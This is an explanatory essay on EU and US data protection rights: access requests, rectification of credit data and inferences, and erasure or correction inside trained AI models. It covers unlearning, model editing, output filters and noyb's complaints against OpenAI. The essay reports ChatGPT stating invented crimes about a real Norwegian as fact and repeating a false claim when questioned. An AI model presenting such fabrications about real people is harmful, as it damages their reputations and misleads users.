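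The Council of the EU's *Consultation on Omnibus VII (GDPR/P2B/ePrivacy) Digital rules* (2026), a working paper with Germany's comments, reproduces the recital that was meant to explain the change. The Commission's examples of abuse include provoking a refusal in order to demand compensation, and offering to withdraw a request in return for a benefit. The Commission wanted to lower the burden of proof for excessive requests, arguing that a person's intentions lie mostly outside the controller's sphere, so the controller may be able to prove abuse only "to a reasonable level". The recital would also have treated "overly broad and undifferentiated requests" as excessive.

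Businesses have reason to want a change. A request costs nothing to send, but answering it can mean searching years of emails and blacking out other people's names by hand. Mondaq's *DSAR abuse after Brillen Rottler* reports that many organisations are receiving more requests made for tactical advantage, and says the judgment is unlikely to help them much in ordinary cases. Companies can also object that access requests let a party to a lawsuit collect personal data from its opponent without asking the judge, when it would normally have to persuade the judge that the documents it wants are relevant.

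Critics answer that the bill would make it harder to find out what controllers do. EDRi's *Beyond Simplification* describes the right of access as a central tool for uncovering unlawful processing, discrimination and profiling. It reads the bill as letting controllers refuse a request because its purpose is not exclusively data protection. The Commission's wording is slightly narrower, because the person must also "abuse" the right. But it ties abuse so closely to the person's purpose that a controller could easily treat any purpose other than data protection as abuse.

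The EDPB's guidelines, which predate the bill, already let controllers refuse a request if the person offers to drop it in exchange for a benefit or sends it only to harass them. The EDPB looks for malice, and its example of a dismissed employee shows that it treats a planned lawsuit as an ordinary reason to request access.

The governments' drafts have moved towards that view. In early 2026 the Council Presidency, which chaired the negotiations, rewrote the recital to cover requests made with an abusive intention that the controller can demonstrate. On the day of the *Brillen Rottler* judgment, Germany proposed that "reasonable grounds to believe" there was such an intention should be enough.

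The Presidency rejected a lower burden of proof in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note of 11 June. It argued that the change would affect people's exercise of their rights, would not match the Court's latest case law and could lead controllers to apply the rule differently. Its draft kept new criteria to help controllers assess whether a request is excessive. The bill is still under negotiation, so its wording may change.

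*Brillen Rottler* has removed much of the need for the Commission's wording, because companies can now refuse people who seek refusals in order to claim money. That wording would also let companies refuse people with a genuine dispute whose interest in the data goes beyond data protection. These people may be the main users of the right of access, since the EDPB suspects that many people think of making a request only once they are in a dispute.

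### Seeking evidence about an automated decision

The effect of the Commission's wording on the applicant would depend on what she wanted to prove. If she only wanted to check her payment history, or to learn why the software rejected her, the GDPR itself would protect her purpose. A lender that refused her access request would be misusing the new rule.

She would be more vulnerable to refusal if she suspected that the lender's model disadvantaged women and wanted her score, her features and the notes on her file for a discrimination claim. That claim would fall under equality law, so the lender could argue that she was using the right of access for something other than protecting her data. She could reply that checking whether the processing was lawful includes checking whether it was discriminatory. That is probably a good argument, but she would have to make it to an authority or a court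 before she saw the evidence, perhaps while the time limit for her discrimination claim was running.

The sentence on broad requests could do more damage, because it would apply whatever her motive. She doesn't know which entry lowered her score, or whether it was in the payment history, a guessed income or something an agency supplied, so she has to ask for everything, and the lender could call that undifferentiated. If she asked only for the data on her application form, she would get a correct copy of what she had typed and would not see the false payment.

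Under the Presidency's June approach, the lender would have to demonstrate that she acted in bad faith, and the refused loan is an obvious innocent explanation for her request. She can make it even harder for the lender to refuse access by writing that she wants to check whether her data are accurate and how the lender used them to reach its decision. The law does not require her to give a reason, but doing so would provide evidence of her purpose if the lender accused her of abuse.

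## Correcting wrong data and inferences

Once the applicant has found the false payment entry in her file, she can demand its rectification under Article 16 of the GDPR, which also covers incomplete data. If she had skipped the payment because the lender had agreed to a payment holiday, the entry would be true but incomplete, and she could have the agreement added.

The accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) also requires the lender to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase wrong data without delay, even if nobody complains.

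### When data count as inaccurate

Some data, such as a date of birth, are simply right or wrong, but the accuracy of other data depends on why the controller collected them, as the EU Court held in *Nowak*. An exam candidate's wrong answers were not inaccurate data, because an exam script is meant to show what the candidate knew and his mistakes helped show this, so he could not use data protection law to correct them afterwards. The data would be inaccurate if the examiners had mixed up his script with someone else's, or if the written comments did not record what the examiner thought.

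In *Case C-247/23, Deldits* (2025), the CJEU applied the same test to a public register. Hungary's asylum authority had registered an Iranian refugee as female. He asked it to change the entry to male and supplied medical certificates about his gender identity. According to the Court, if the authority had collected this data to identify him, the entry would appear to refer to his lived gender identity, not the one assigned to him at birth. Hungary has no procedure for legally recognising a transgender identity, but the Court held that the state could not use this gap to limit his right to a correction.

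The test favours whoever defines the purpose, usually the controller. EU Law Analysis (2026) describes a later Hungarian case in which a claimant relied on *Deldits* to request that her entry in the national address register be changed from male to female. She argued that the register recorded "sex", not "sex at birth". Hungary's highest court, the Kúria, refused her request.

The loan applicant is in an easier position. A lender records payments to see whether customers pay on time, so it can't plausibly name a purpose that would justify recording an on-time payment as missed.

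### From the request to the correction

The applicant can make her request in any form, and the lender has the same deadlines and the same duty to give reasons for a refusal as with an access request.

A person who asks for a correction should send evidence. Controllers generally have to be able to show that they comply with the accuracy principle, but the burden of proof falls on the person who demands a correction, according to Häuselmann and Custers (2024) in *The Right to Rectification and Inferred Personal Data*. They conclude from European and national case law that the evidence must be objectively verifiable. The EU Court limits how much a controller can ask for. In *Deldits*, an authority wanted proof of gender reassignment surgery, and the Court ruled that it could not require this before correcting a person's recorded gender, as Agence Europe reports. If the dispute is about when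 a payment was made, a bank statement showing the date should be enough.

While the lender checks her evidence, she can ask it under Article 18 to restrict its use of the disputed entry. The lender may then keep the entry but normally can't use it without her consent, except for legal claims, to protect someone else's rights or for an important public interest. If she applies again in the meantime, the lender's formula will still need a number for missed payments, so the lender would have to leave out the disputed one or wait until it had finished checking. The lender must tell her before it lifts the restriction. It has to restrict the entry only if she asks, so few people who don't know about this protection are likely to benefit from it.

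Article 19 requires the lender to report the correction to everyone it gave the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The lender doesn't have to tell a credit agency that supplied the false entry, because the duty covers only recipients of the lender's data. The applicant has to ask the agency separately to correct its record, and the agency must then notify the customers it gave the entry to.

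### Disputing a credit report in the United States

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gives Americans a more detailed correction procedure, but only for reports by credit bureaus and similar companies. The three largest bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, compile their reports from data that lenders, debt collectors and other firms supply. Lawyers call these firms furnishers.

Someone who finds an error can dispute it with the bureau. The bureau must pass the dispute to the furnisher within five business days and must normally finish a reasonable investigation, free of charge, within 30 days. It can take 15 more days if the person sends further information during that time. The furnisher must investigate too and report back. If the entry turns out to be wrong or incomplete, or if nobody can verify it, the bureau must correct or delete it. Otherwise the person can add a short statement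 to the file explaining the dispute. The bureau must include the statement, or a summary of it, in later reports that contain the entry.

| | GDPR | Fair Credit Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|
| Where to send the request | Any controller that holds the data | The bureau or the furnisher |
| Time limit | One month, plus up to two more | 30 days, plus up to 15 more |
| Disputed data in the meantime | The controller must stop using them if the person asks | They stay in the report, but the furnisher must mark them as disputed |
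| If nobody can prove the entry right or wrong | The person may fail for lack of evidence | The bureau must correct or delete it |
| Who learns of a correction | Every recipient, with exceptions | Recent recipients whom the person names |

The American rule on unverifiable data is better for the person on paper, but in practice a furnisher can "verify" an entry by checking the same records that produced the mistake. In the lender's case, an employee would find the missed payment in the payment history and confirm the wrong entry. To discover the mistake, someone has to compare the record with the applicant's bank statement. The bureaus and furnishers exchange disputes through a shared computer system, which didn't let furnishers see the documents people had sent until the industry changed it around 2013.

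ProPublica (2026) describes how disputing a credit record can go wrong. Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, found her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan on her credit report. Her score fell by about 85 points. She disputed the debt with the credit bureaus twice and then complained to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. All three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt as hers. In December 2025 she disputed it again, enclosing a letter from the loan's account manager confirming that she was not responsible. TransUnion replied with a postcard saying it believed the request had not come from her. She sued all three bureaus in January 2026.

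### How often reports are wrong and disputes succeed

Congress required the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to find out how common such errors were. Its main study appeared in 2012, and the FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015) describes the results and a follow-up.

The researchers drew 1,001 people from a large random sample that the bureaus supplied. People with low scores were less likely to take part, so the researchers sent them more invitations to make the participants match the population. A researcher reviewed all three credit reports with each participant by phone. If the participant noticed an error that could affect their score, the researcher prepared a dispute letter for them to send. At least eight weeks later, the researchers obtained new reports, and Fair Isaac, the company behind the widely used FICO score, calculated how the corrections had changed the scores.

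Of the 1,001 participants:

- 262 (26%) found at least one potentially important error;
- 206 (21%) got at least one report changed, which is 79% of those who disputed something;
- 129 (13%) had a different score afterwards, which was higher for 120 of them and lower for nine;
- 52 (5%) moved to a better risk category, which could have got them a cheaper car loan.

For more than half of the people whose credit score changed, the largest change was under 20 points. Most errors therefore mattered little, but about one person in twenty might have been paying more for credit because of a mistake.

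The study counted an error as confirmed if the bureau changed the report. This could overstate the number of errors, because bureaus must also delete true entries that nobody can verify. It could also understate it, because 56 participants disputed something and got no change, and another 109 got only some of the changes they wanted. A year later, the researchers interviewed 121 participants who had unresolved disputes. Of these, 37 now accepted that the bureau had been right, while 84 still thought their report was wrong. Half of the 84 planned to drop the dispute. The researchers also found that deleted entries had come back for only two of 202 people.

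The 79% success rate is probably higher than most people could expect on their own, because these participants had a trained researcher to help them find errors and write the letter.

The study is now more than a decade old, though the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, still relied on its error rates in a June 2026 issue brief (NCLC (2026)). Newer figures come mostly from complaints, which don't measure how often reports contain errors. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) counts about 5.8 million complaints about credit and consumer reporting in 2025, 88% of all complaints the regulator received. The most common issue was incorrect information. Companies closed 40% of the complaints they received on the subject with non-monetary relief, such as a corrected report, and 51% with only an explanation.

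The 5.8 million complaints came from a smaller number of people, since someone with one error may complain about all three bureaus and the furnisher, and some people complain repeatedly. Credit repair companies, which charge people to challenge negative entries, also file complaints, and the CFPB says that language models and AI agents have added to the demands on the system. Some complaints dispute entries that are true. So the rise from earlier years doesn't show that credit reports have become less accurate.

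The share of complaints that end in relief is also hard to interpret. ProPublica found that Experian granted relief in nearly 20% of complaints in 2024 but in less than 1% in 2025, and that TransUnion's rate had roughly halved by October 2025. Equifax's rate did not fall similarly. In January 2025, Equifax had agreed to a CFPB order to pay $15 million and improve its handling of disputes. The Trump administration's cuts to the agency soon eased the pressure on the other two companies. Experian and TransUnion say that many complaints are illegitimate, and TransUnion says it now sends some of them to another internal channel.

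The CFPB gives a more favourable picture. In June 2026, it reported that the three bureaus had closed 2.1 million complaints with relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. It also found that companies had used different definitions of relief, so part of the gap between the bureaus may come from labelling. But different definitions can't easily explain why Experian's own rate fell so sharply within a year, unless the company changed how it labelled its answers.

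The regulator has also made it harder to complain. Since February 2026 it has told people to dispute an error with the bureau first and wait up to 45 days before complaining to it, according to Native Finance's *CFPB Tightens Complaint Portal Rules for Credit Report Disputes* (2026). This matches the order in the Fair Credit Reporting Act, but it also moves more disputes out of public view, because the bureaus don't publish how many direct disputes succeed.

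It can even be unclear whether a person disputed an error directly with the credit bureau. About 90% of people who complained about a bureau said they had already tried to fix the problem with it. From 2024 to mid-2025, Experian confirmed this for roughly 90% of complaints, Equifax for around 37% and TransUnion for around 30%, according to the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025).

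Staffing may explain some of the poor investigations. ProPublica reports that in 2021 TransUnion had 171 employees to respond to disputes over 38 million entries, or about 222,000 entries each. Nobody could examine a bank statement for each of that many entries. The company says it has hired more employees since then.

### A corrected file and an unchanged refusal

Suppose that the loan applicant's request succeeds and the lender deletes the missed payment. Her features are now an income of 30 thousand, no missed payments and one year at her address:

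z = −1.0 + 1.2 − 0 + 0.1 = 0.3

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3)) ≈ 0.57

This is above the 0.5 threshold, so the software would approve her. But the lender has already refused her, and correcting the payment history does not undo that.

She has a good argument that the lender must correct the score as well. The 0.38 describes an applicant who missed a payment, so keeping it as an assessment of her is like keeping another candidate's script under *Nowak*'s name. The record of the refusal, however, is accurate because the lender did refuse her. If the lender did only what Article 16 requires, her file would show a score of 0.57 and a refusal.

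Several laws help a rejected loan applicant get a new decision. If software alone refused her, she can contest the refusal under Article 22 of the GDPR. Under the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, she can ask the lender to review an automated assessment of her creditworthiness and the decision based on it, even if an employee had the final say. Colorado's new law provides for both correction and human review. The Fair Credit Reporting Act doesn't oblige a lender to reconsider, so an American applicant with a corrected report may have to apply again.

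A review doesn't guarantee her a loan. If the lender had raised its threshold to 0.6 since refusing her, it might refuse her again even with a correct file. She could argue that the lender should apply the rule in force when it made its mistake, but the right to correct data doesn't settle that question.

### Why an inference is harder to correct

A document can disprove some inferences, as it disproved the missed payment. If the lender infers the wrong income from her spending, she can send a payslip.

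A prediction is harder to disprove. Suppose she really did miss the payment, so the formula's result of 0.38 is correct. The lender is estimating that 38 out of 100 applicants like her would repay. She may be certain that she would have repaid, and she may be right, but she would then be one of the 38, which is consistent with the estimate.

Evidence about many applicants could show that the estimate is wrong. If 60 out of 100 people with a score of 0.38 repaid, the model would be underestimating their chance of repaying. But she doesn't have these people's records, and her lender may not have the evidence either, because it refuses everyone who scores below 0.5 and never learns whether they would have repaid. Lenders sometimes try to estimate this, a practice called reject inference, but the result is also an estimate, so it is a weak check on the model's score.

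Häuselmann and Custers call this the verifiability problem. They add that a person must also prove that the replacement is accurate. The applicant might think her score should be 0.9, but she has no objective proof. They find the same difficulty with software that claims to detect emotions. One test of eight commercial programs that read facial expressions found accuracy of only 48% to 62%. If such a program labels a customer angry, only the customer knows how they felt, but Häuselmann and Custers doubt that the customer's word would count as objective evidence.

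Lawyers disagree about whether the right to rectification covers such conclusions at all. In the SCHUFA case, the Court's adviser, Advocate General Pikamäe, mentioned correction only for the data that go into a credit score. Häuselmann and Custers argue that the right covers the score too, because Article 16 applies to all personal data. The authorities' 2018 guidelines on automated decisions support their view. In the guidelines' example, a doctor's computer system places a patient in a group with a high risk of heart disease. The profile is not necessarily wrong if the patient never becomes ill, but the patient can still add a statement with further information. The applicant could use such a statement to explain that she missed the payment while she was in hospital. But the GDPR doesn't say what the controller must do with the statement. A formula with three features can't use it, so it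 would make a difference only if a person read it.

Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Opinions can be Incorrect! In our Opinion*, suggest a better way to decide when a conclusion about someone is inaccurate. In a shorter article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, they describe an opinion as facts about someone combined with a framework for interpreting them, either of which can be faulty. The false missed payment is a faulty fact. The framework would be faulty if, for example, the lender used a model trained on business loans to assess personal ones. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius accept that some opinions have a margin of error that is appropriate in context, so uncertainty alone doesn't make an estimate inaccurate.

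This approach gives the applicant something she could prove without predicting her own future. But to prove it, she needs to know how the lender built the model, which she can't learn from access to her own data.

### A right to reasonable inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019) argue that controllers should justify their inferences before using them widely. They call inferences "economy class" personal data because people have weaker rights over them than over the data they supply. They read the EU Court's rulings in *YS* and *Nowak* as confining data protection law mostly to the data that go into an assessment, so someone who disputes the assessment itself has to rely on other laws.

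The new right would apply to high-risk inferences. These are inferences that invade someone's privacy or damage their reputation, and those that are hard to verify but that controllers use for important decisions. A credit score falls into the second group. The controller would have to explain:

- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision;
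- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

The lender in the example would have to explain why time at an address should count. It might show that people who have moved recently repay less often. Critics could reply that the feature penalises young people and renters, who tend to move more, and that the correlation does not justify this. After the lender had used the score, the applicant could challenge it as unreasonable even if she couldn't prove it false.

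Wachter and Mittelstadt cite as a precedent a German law that, from 2010, required credit scorers to use scientifically sound methods and relevant data, and barred predictions based only on someone's address. In 2018, Germany replaced this rule with a similar one, which the EU Court seriously doubted in the SCHUFA case.

Häuselmann and Custers doubt that the proposal would solve the verifiability problem, because controllers could easily claim that their methods are reliable. The objection is convincing when a lender has repayment data only on the customers it approved, since its statistics could look excellent even though they leave out the people it refused. Wachter and Mittelstadt partly anticipate the problem, as they don't want controllers to decide on their own whether an inference justifies the harm it does. But the proposal depends on outsiders checking the statistics, which few applicants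 could do.

The remedy would also be limited, since a successful argument wouldn't guarantee a different inference or decision. Wachter and Mittelstadt accept that companies should remain free to decide how they evaluate people. The applicant and the lender would exchange reasons, but the lender could still keep her score at 0.38.

The EU has not adopted this right, but later laws and rulings contain parts of it. The Consumer Credit Directive bars lenders from using special categories of data, such as health data, or information from social networks to assess creditworthiness. In the SCHUFA case, the Court held that a national law authorising automated scoring must require appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures. From December 2027, the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring, to state how accurate the systems are in the instructions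 for use, which go to the lender rather than the applicant.

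## Correction and erasure inside trained models

A lender's employee can correct a false entry in a loan applicant's payment history in seconds, because the entry sits in one known place in the database and changing it leaves every other entry as it was. But if the lender also used her history to train its model, the mistake has influenced the model's weights, which other people's data also shaped.

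Weights are one kind of parameter, the general name for the numbers a model acquires in training. Many training procedures go through the records in small batches and adjust all the parameters after each batch:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

The gradient measures how the model's error on the batch would change if each parameter changed slightly. It depends on the current parameters, which depend on every earlier batch. If the lender removed one record from the middle of the sequence, every later adjustment would start from different parameters, so the lender can't undo the record's effect by reversing the one adjustment it caused. A large language model has billions of parameters, and its developer has no list of the ones that a sentence about a particular person affected.

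### Three places where the data may sit

A person's data can be in the input a model uses to make a decision, in its training set, or in its parameters. For the loan applicant, the input matters most, because deleting the false missed payment from it is enough to lift her score above the threshold.

Correcting the training set does much less for her. Suppose it wrongly records that she failed to repay an earlier loan from this lender. Take a simple model whose score for her is the share of 1,000 past borrowers with the same features who repaid. If 380 repaid, her score is 0.380. Correcting her old record raises it to 381 out of 1,000, or 0.381, and the lender still refuses her. It would take 120 such corrections to reach the threshold of 0.5. Deleting her record raises the score even less, to 380 out of 999, or 0.3804.

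The lender's real formula uses all past loans at once, but each record still counts for less as the number of records grows. A single record can matter more for people with few others like them. With only ten comparable borrowers, correcting one label could raise the score from 0.4 to 0.5 and change the outcome. A mistake that many records share can also matter. If a credit agency had miscoded 150 of the 1,000 borrowers as defaulters, correcting them all would raise the score to 0.53, but each borrower can demand only the correction of their own record.

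The parameters matter most when a model answers questions about people from what it learned in training. If a recruiter asks a chatbot about a job candidate and supplies no documents, there is no input record to correct.

### Whether a model contains personal data

Article 17 of the GDPR lets people have their personal data erased on certain grounds, for example because the controller no longer needs the data or processed it unlawfully. Whether this right, or the right to rectification, applies to a trained model's parameters depends on whether the parameters contain personal data.

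Veale, Binns and Edwards (2018), in *Algorithms that remember*, argued that some models could legally count as personal data. They relied on two kinds of attack from computer security research. A model inversion attack uses a model to reconstruct data about people in its training set. A membership inference attack works out whether a particular person's record was in that set. Both show that a model can reveal information about the people whose data trained it.

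The Hamburg Data Protection Commissioner's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues, by contrast, that language models do not store personal data. These models process text as tokens, which are usually fragments of words. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the parameters record only how fragments tend to follow one another. The Commissioner contrasts this with data that the EU Court has treated as personal, such as exam answers and vehicle identification numbers, which point to a specific person or their property. He accepts that researchers have made models reproduce training data, but thinks such attacks may take disproportionate effort or even be illegal, and so wouldn't be a realistic way to identify anyone. On this view, people can make requests about a chatbot's inputs, outputs and training data, but not about the model itself. The Danish authority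 reached a similar conclusion in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

Five months after the Hamburg paper, the EDPB answered a request from the Irish authority with *Opinion 28/2024* (2024). The EDPB accepts that training data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that information may relate to a person even if its encoding hides the connection. It considers a model anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set, or obtain such data by querying the model, even by accident. It says authorities should decide this case by case. Some models can never count as anonymous, such as one tuned to imitate a particular person's voice.

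The two authorities disagree mainly about whether to examine the form in which a model holds information, as Hamburg does, or what people can get out of it, as the EDPB does. The EDPB's approach fits the GDPR better, because the regulation's test is whether someone could identify a person by means they are reasonably likely to use, and the format of the data doesn't settle that. Extraction can also be cheap. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini, Jonathan Hayase and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 passages of its training data word for word. A plain question is often enough to get a well-known person's correct date of birth.

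But the Hamburg view is somewhat persuasive for people who appear in the training data only once or twice, since the model may retain nothing about them. In *Language models with and without personal data*, a law firm's blog post, Vischer rejects the Hamburg analysis but also doubts that data protection law always covers a language model.

The dispute has continued since the EDPB's opinion. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025) concludes that all large language models memorise some training data, so the GDPR still applies after training if the data identify people. The German federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI (2025), opened a public consultation on the premise that language models can reproduce personal information verbatim. Two courts considered a similar question in copyright law in November 2025.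 The Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of memorised song lyrics. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that an image model that stored no pictures was not an infringing copy. Both were first-instance rulings, and they bear on data protection only by analogy.

The lender's model should count as anonymous even under the EDPB's test, because nobody could recover one borrower's history from four weights fitted to thousands of loans.

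### False statements about real people

The Vienna-based campaign group noyb has brought two complaints about ChatGPT's accuracy. The first, filed with the Austrian authority on 29 April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI told him that it couldn't correct the date, and that it could block the date only by blocking everything ChatGPT produced about him.

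The case log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records little progress since then. The Austrian authority attempted a settlement in May 2024. OpenAI then answered the man's access request, but noyb still considered the answer incomplete. In September the authority concluded that it lacked sole jurisdiction. By January 2025 a complaint-handling unit at Ireland's Data Protection Commission had the complaint, because OpenAI has its main EU establishment in Dublin. The log still listed the case as pending at the end of 2025.

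The second complaint concerns a more serious error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to murder the third and was serving 21 years in prison. The crimes and the sentence were false, but the answer correctly gave his home town and number of sons. According to the complaint by noyb (2025), OpenAI sent him a template answer when he objected. The group asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the statement and to fine-tune the model (train it further on selected examples) so that it would produce accurate results about him.

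The group noyb also tried to keep this case out of Ireland, arguing that OpenAI's Dublin office mostly did sales work and that people in the United States made the decisions about the model. The Irish authority had nevertheless taken the lead by June 2025, and noyb still listed the complaint as pending in November 2026, 20 months after filing it.

The Irish authority will have to decide whether an invented statement is personal data. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026), Jansen argues that the answer depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. The statement about Holmen should easily qualify as personal data under that test, since ChatGPT presented the invented conviction as fact and attached it to his full name.

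The EU Court judges the accuracy of personal data by the purpose for which the controller collected them. OpenAI told Canada's privacy regulators that it uses personal information to build models that produce relevant text by predicting the next word. By that standard, a false but fluent statement could count as accurate. The regulators looked instead at how people use the answers, because errors that are tolerable in a wedding speech would be unacceptable in a job application. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) notes that OpenAI lets customers use ChatGPT to support decisions about jobs and finances if a human reviews them.

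The investigation covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has since retired. In the regulators' own tests, ChatGPT wrongly linked an academic to a research project and repeated the claim when they questioned it. The federal, Alberta and British Columbia regulators found that OpenAI had broken their accuracy rules. Quebec's regulator did not, because Quebec's rule applies only when an organisation uses the information to make a decision about the person.

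### Retraining without the record

Retraining from scratch on corrected data is the only remedy that guarantees the old record no longer affects the parameters. The lender can do this cheaply because a computer can fit its model's four weights in moments. Retraining a large language model costs far more. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the cost of training GPT-4 at more than $100 million.

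Companies don't retrain such a model for one person, but they train new models regularly and can leave that person's data out of the next one. OpenAI promises to do this. The old parameters, however, stay in use until the company retires the model. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and remained in service until April 2025, so someone who asked for erasure in its first month could have waited two years.

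OpenAI also has to find the data, and a settled Dutch complaint shows how hard that can be. In June 2023, an unnamed person asked for all the personal data OpenAI had used in training. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), OpenAI explained that its training data are not indexed by person. It can search for a verified identifier such as an email address, but this wouldn't find everything about someone. It searched for the complainant's email address, found nothing, and promised to filter their verified data out of future training. An email search reveals little about someone whom strangers discuss by name on a forum. The complainant said in October 2024 that they were still dissatisfied, but the commission treated the complaint as resolved because they did not reply to its final letter.

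The Canadian regulators found that OpenAI would often tell people with common names only whether their name appeared in its training data. OpenAI now uses a tool that masks names, phone numbers and other identifiers before training. This protects people who never make a request, though OpenAI introduced it after training the models under investigation.

### Splitting the training data

A controller can reduce the computation needed for retraining by dividing the training data in advance. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Lucas Bourtoule, Varun Chandrasekaran, Christopher Choquette-Choo and colleagues proposed splitting the data into separate shards, training a small model on each, and combining the models' predictions by vote. To erase a record, the controller retrains only the model whose shard contained it. The guarantee is as good as with full retraining, because no other model was trained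 on the record.

If the lender splits 100,000 loans into 20 shards of 5,000, one request means retraining on 5% of the data. The saving shrinks when requests arrive together. Twenty requests spread at random would affect about 13 of the 20 shards (20 × (1 − 0.95²⁰) ≈ 12.8), or nearly two thirds of the data. Bourtoule and colleagues found this method 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a set of shopping records and 2.45 times as fast on images of house numbers. On a harder image task it was only 1.36 times as fast and slightly less accurate. Each model learns from fewer records, which is a particular problem for language models because they need so much text.

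*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia, Farhat et al., 2025) applies a related idea to language models. Each contributing organisation trains its own module on its data, and the operator can later switch that module off without retraining anything. This works well for a publisher that withdraws its archive, but it would do little for Holmen, whose details could be scattered across many modules.

### Approximate unlearning

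Machine unlearning in the narrower sense means adjusting a finished model to try to remove the influence of chosen data. A common method reverses training by changing the parameters to increase the model's error on that data, while further training on other data limits the damage to its other abilities.

For simple models, removing a record's influence can come with a mathematical guarantee. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Chuan Guo, Tom Goldstein, Awni Hannun and Laurens van der Maaten, 2020) shows how to remove a record from certain linear models in a single update, leaving a model that is statistically almost indistinguishable from one trained without that record. With suitable preparation, the method could apply to the lender's formula.

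Large language models have no comparable guarantee, so researchers test whether the information is gone. In *TOFU* (2024), Pratyush Maini, Zhili Feng, Avi Schwarzschild and colleagues invented 200 authors, trained a model on 20 questions and answers about each, and tried to make it forget some of the authors. Because these authors didn't exist, the researchers could compare the result with a model that had never been trained on them. None of the methods they tried came close to matching that model.

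Later tests show how easily the information can return. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested quantization, which rounds a model's parameters so that it needs less memory. After unlearning with methods designed to preserve their other abilities, models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. Rounding to 4 bits per parameter raised this to 83%. These methods change the parameters so slightly that rounding can undo many of the changes. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Zora Che and colleagues undid leading unlearning methods with 16 steps of further training. They tested dangerous biological knowledge, and the results may differ for a few facts about a private person.

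These attacks require access to the parameters, so they matter most for models that anyone can download. Someone using a chatbot can't round the model's parameters, though the company may do so to save money. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that removing specific personal information from its language models by "untraining" them was not feasible.

### Editing a single fact

Unlearning removes information, whereas Holmen and the public figure wanted ChatGPT to give correct information. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng, David Bau, Alex Andonian and Yonatan Belinkov introduced a method for replacing one fact. They treat a grid of parameters W in the middle of the model as a lookup table. When the model reads a name, it produces a list of numbers k, and the grid turns it into another list, Wk, which helps determine what the model writes about the person.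 The method calculates the list v that would lead to the right fact and changes the grid to

W′ = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ

The list u satisfies uᵀk = 1, so W′k = Wk + (v − Wk) = v, as intended. Many lists meet that condition, and the method uses one that should change how the model handles other names as little as possible.

Editing is fast, and in early tests it nearly always worked. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), by Wanli Yang, Fei Sun, Jiajun Tan and colleagues, argues that those tests were too easy because they fed the model the correct words of the answer as it went along, so an early mistake couldn't affect the words that followed. Under realistic conditions, the average success rate fell from about 96% to 38.5%, and the methods broke down badly after only 1,000 successive edits. A service with hundreds of millions of users could receive that many correction requests in a short time.

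Editing also suits the date of birth better than Holmen's case, because the date has one right value, while ChatGPT could generate countless falsehoods about Holmen. To make the model describe him accurately, OpenAI would have to train it on more information about a private man.

### Filtering the output

An output filter stops certain text from reaching the user without changing the model's parameters. OpenAI relies on such filters for both correction and deletion. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), the company first checks that the information relates to the person making the request. If it can't correct a confirmed error, it adds the person's verified details to a blocklist.

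Filters cost little and take effect at once, but they guarantee only that one company's product won't display a particular piece of text. A filter that looks for exact matches misses the same information when it is worded differently. Daphne Ippolito, Florian Tramèr, Milad Nasr and colleagues built a filter that blocked every verbatim copy of the training data, and found that slightly altered prompts still extracted the information (*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, 2022).

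Filters can also block too much. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped responding whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer", which many people share. OpenAI blamed a tool that had flagged the name by mistake. OpenAI has since developed a way to block individual details about public figures while leaving the rest available, which would have addressed the main difficulty in noyb's first complaint. The Canadian regulators called the blocklist pragmatic but found a gap when OpenAI can't verify a person's connection to the information. Someone with a common name may therefore be unable to stop a false statement about them.

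### Answering from retrieved documents

A chatbot can also look up current documents and base its answer on them. For some correction requests, OpenAI can steer the model towards a web search when a prompt concerns the person who made the request. Searching doesn't change the model's parameters either, and the model may still misread a page, but users can check the sources. The search makes each answer slower and more expensive.

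The figures that OpenAI gave the Canadian regulators suggest that web access greatly improves accuracy. Without it, different models answered between 15.5% and 70% of questions about people correctly, with an average of 41%. In a later test, GPT-5-Thinking wrote short biographies of notable people, and 3.7% of its statements were wrong without web access and 1.0% with it. The two tests are too different to compare directly, and both come from OpenAI. Even a low error rate adds up over a long answer. If a biography contains 40 statements and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is about one in three at an error rate of 1.0% and nearly 80% at 3.7%.

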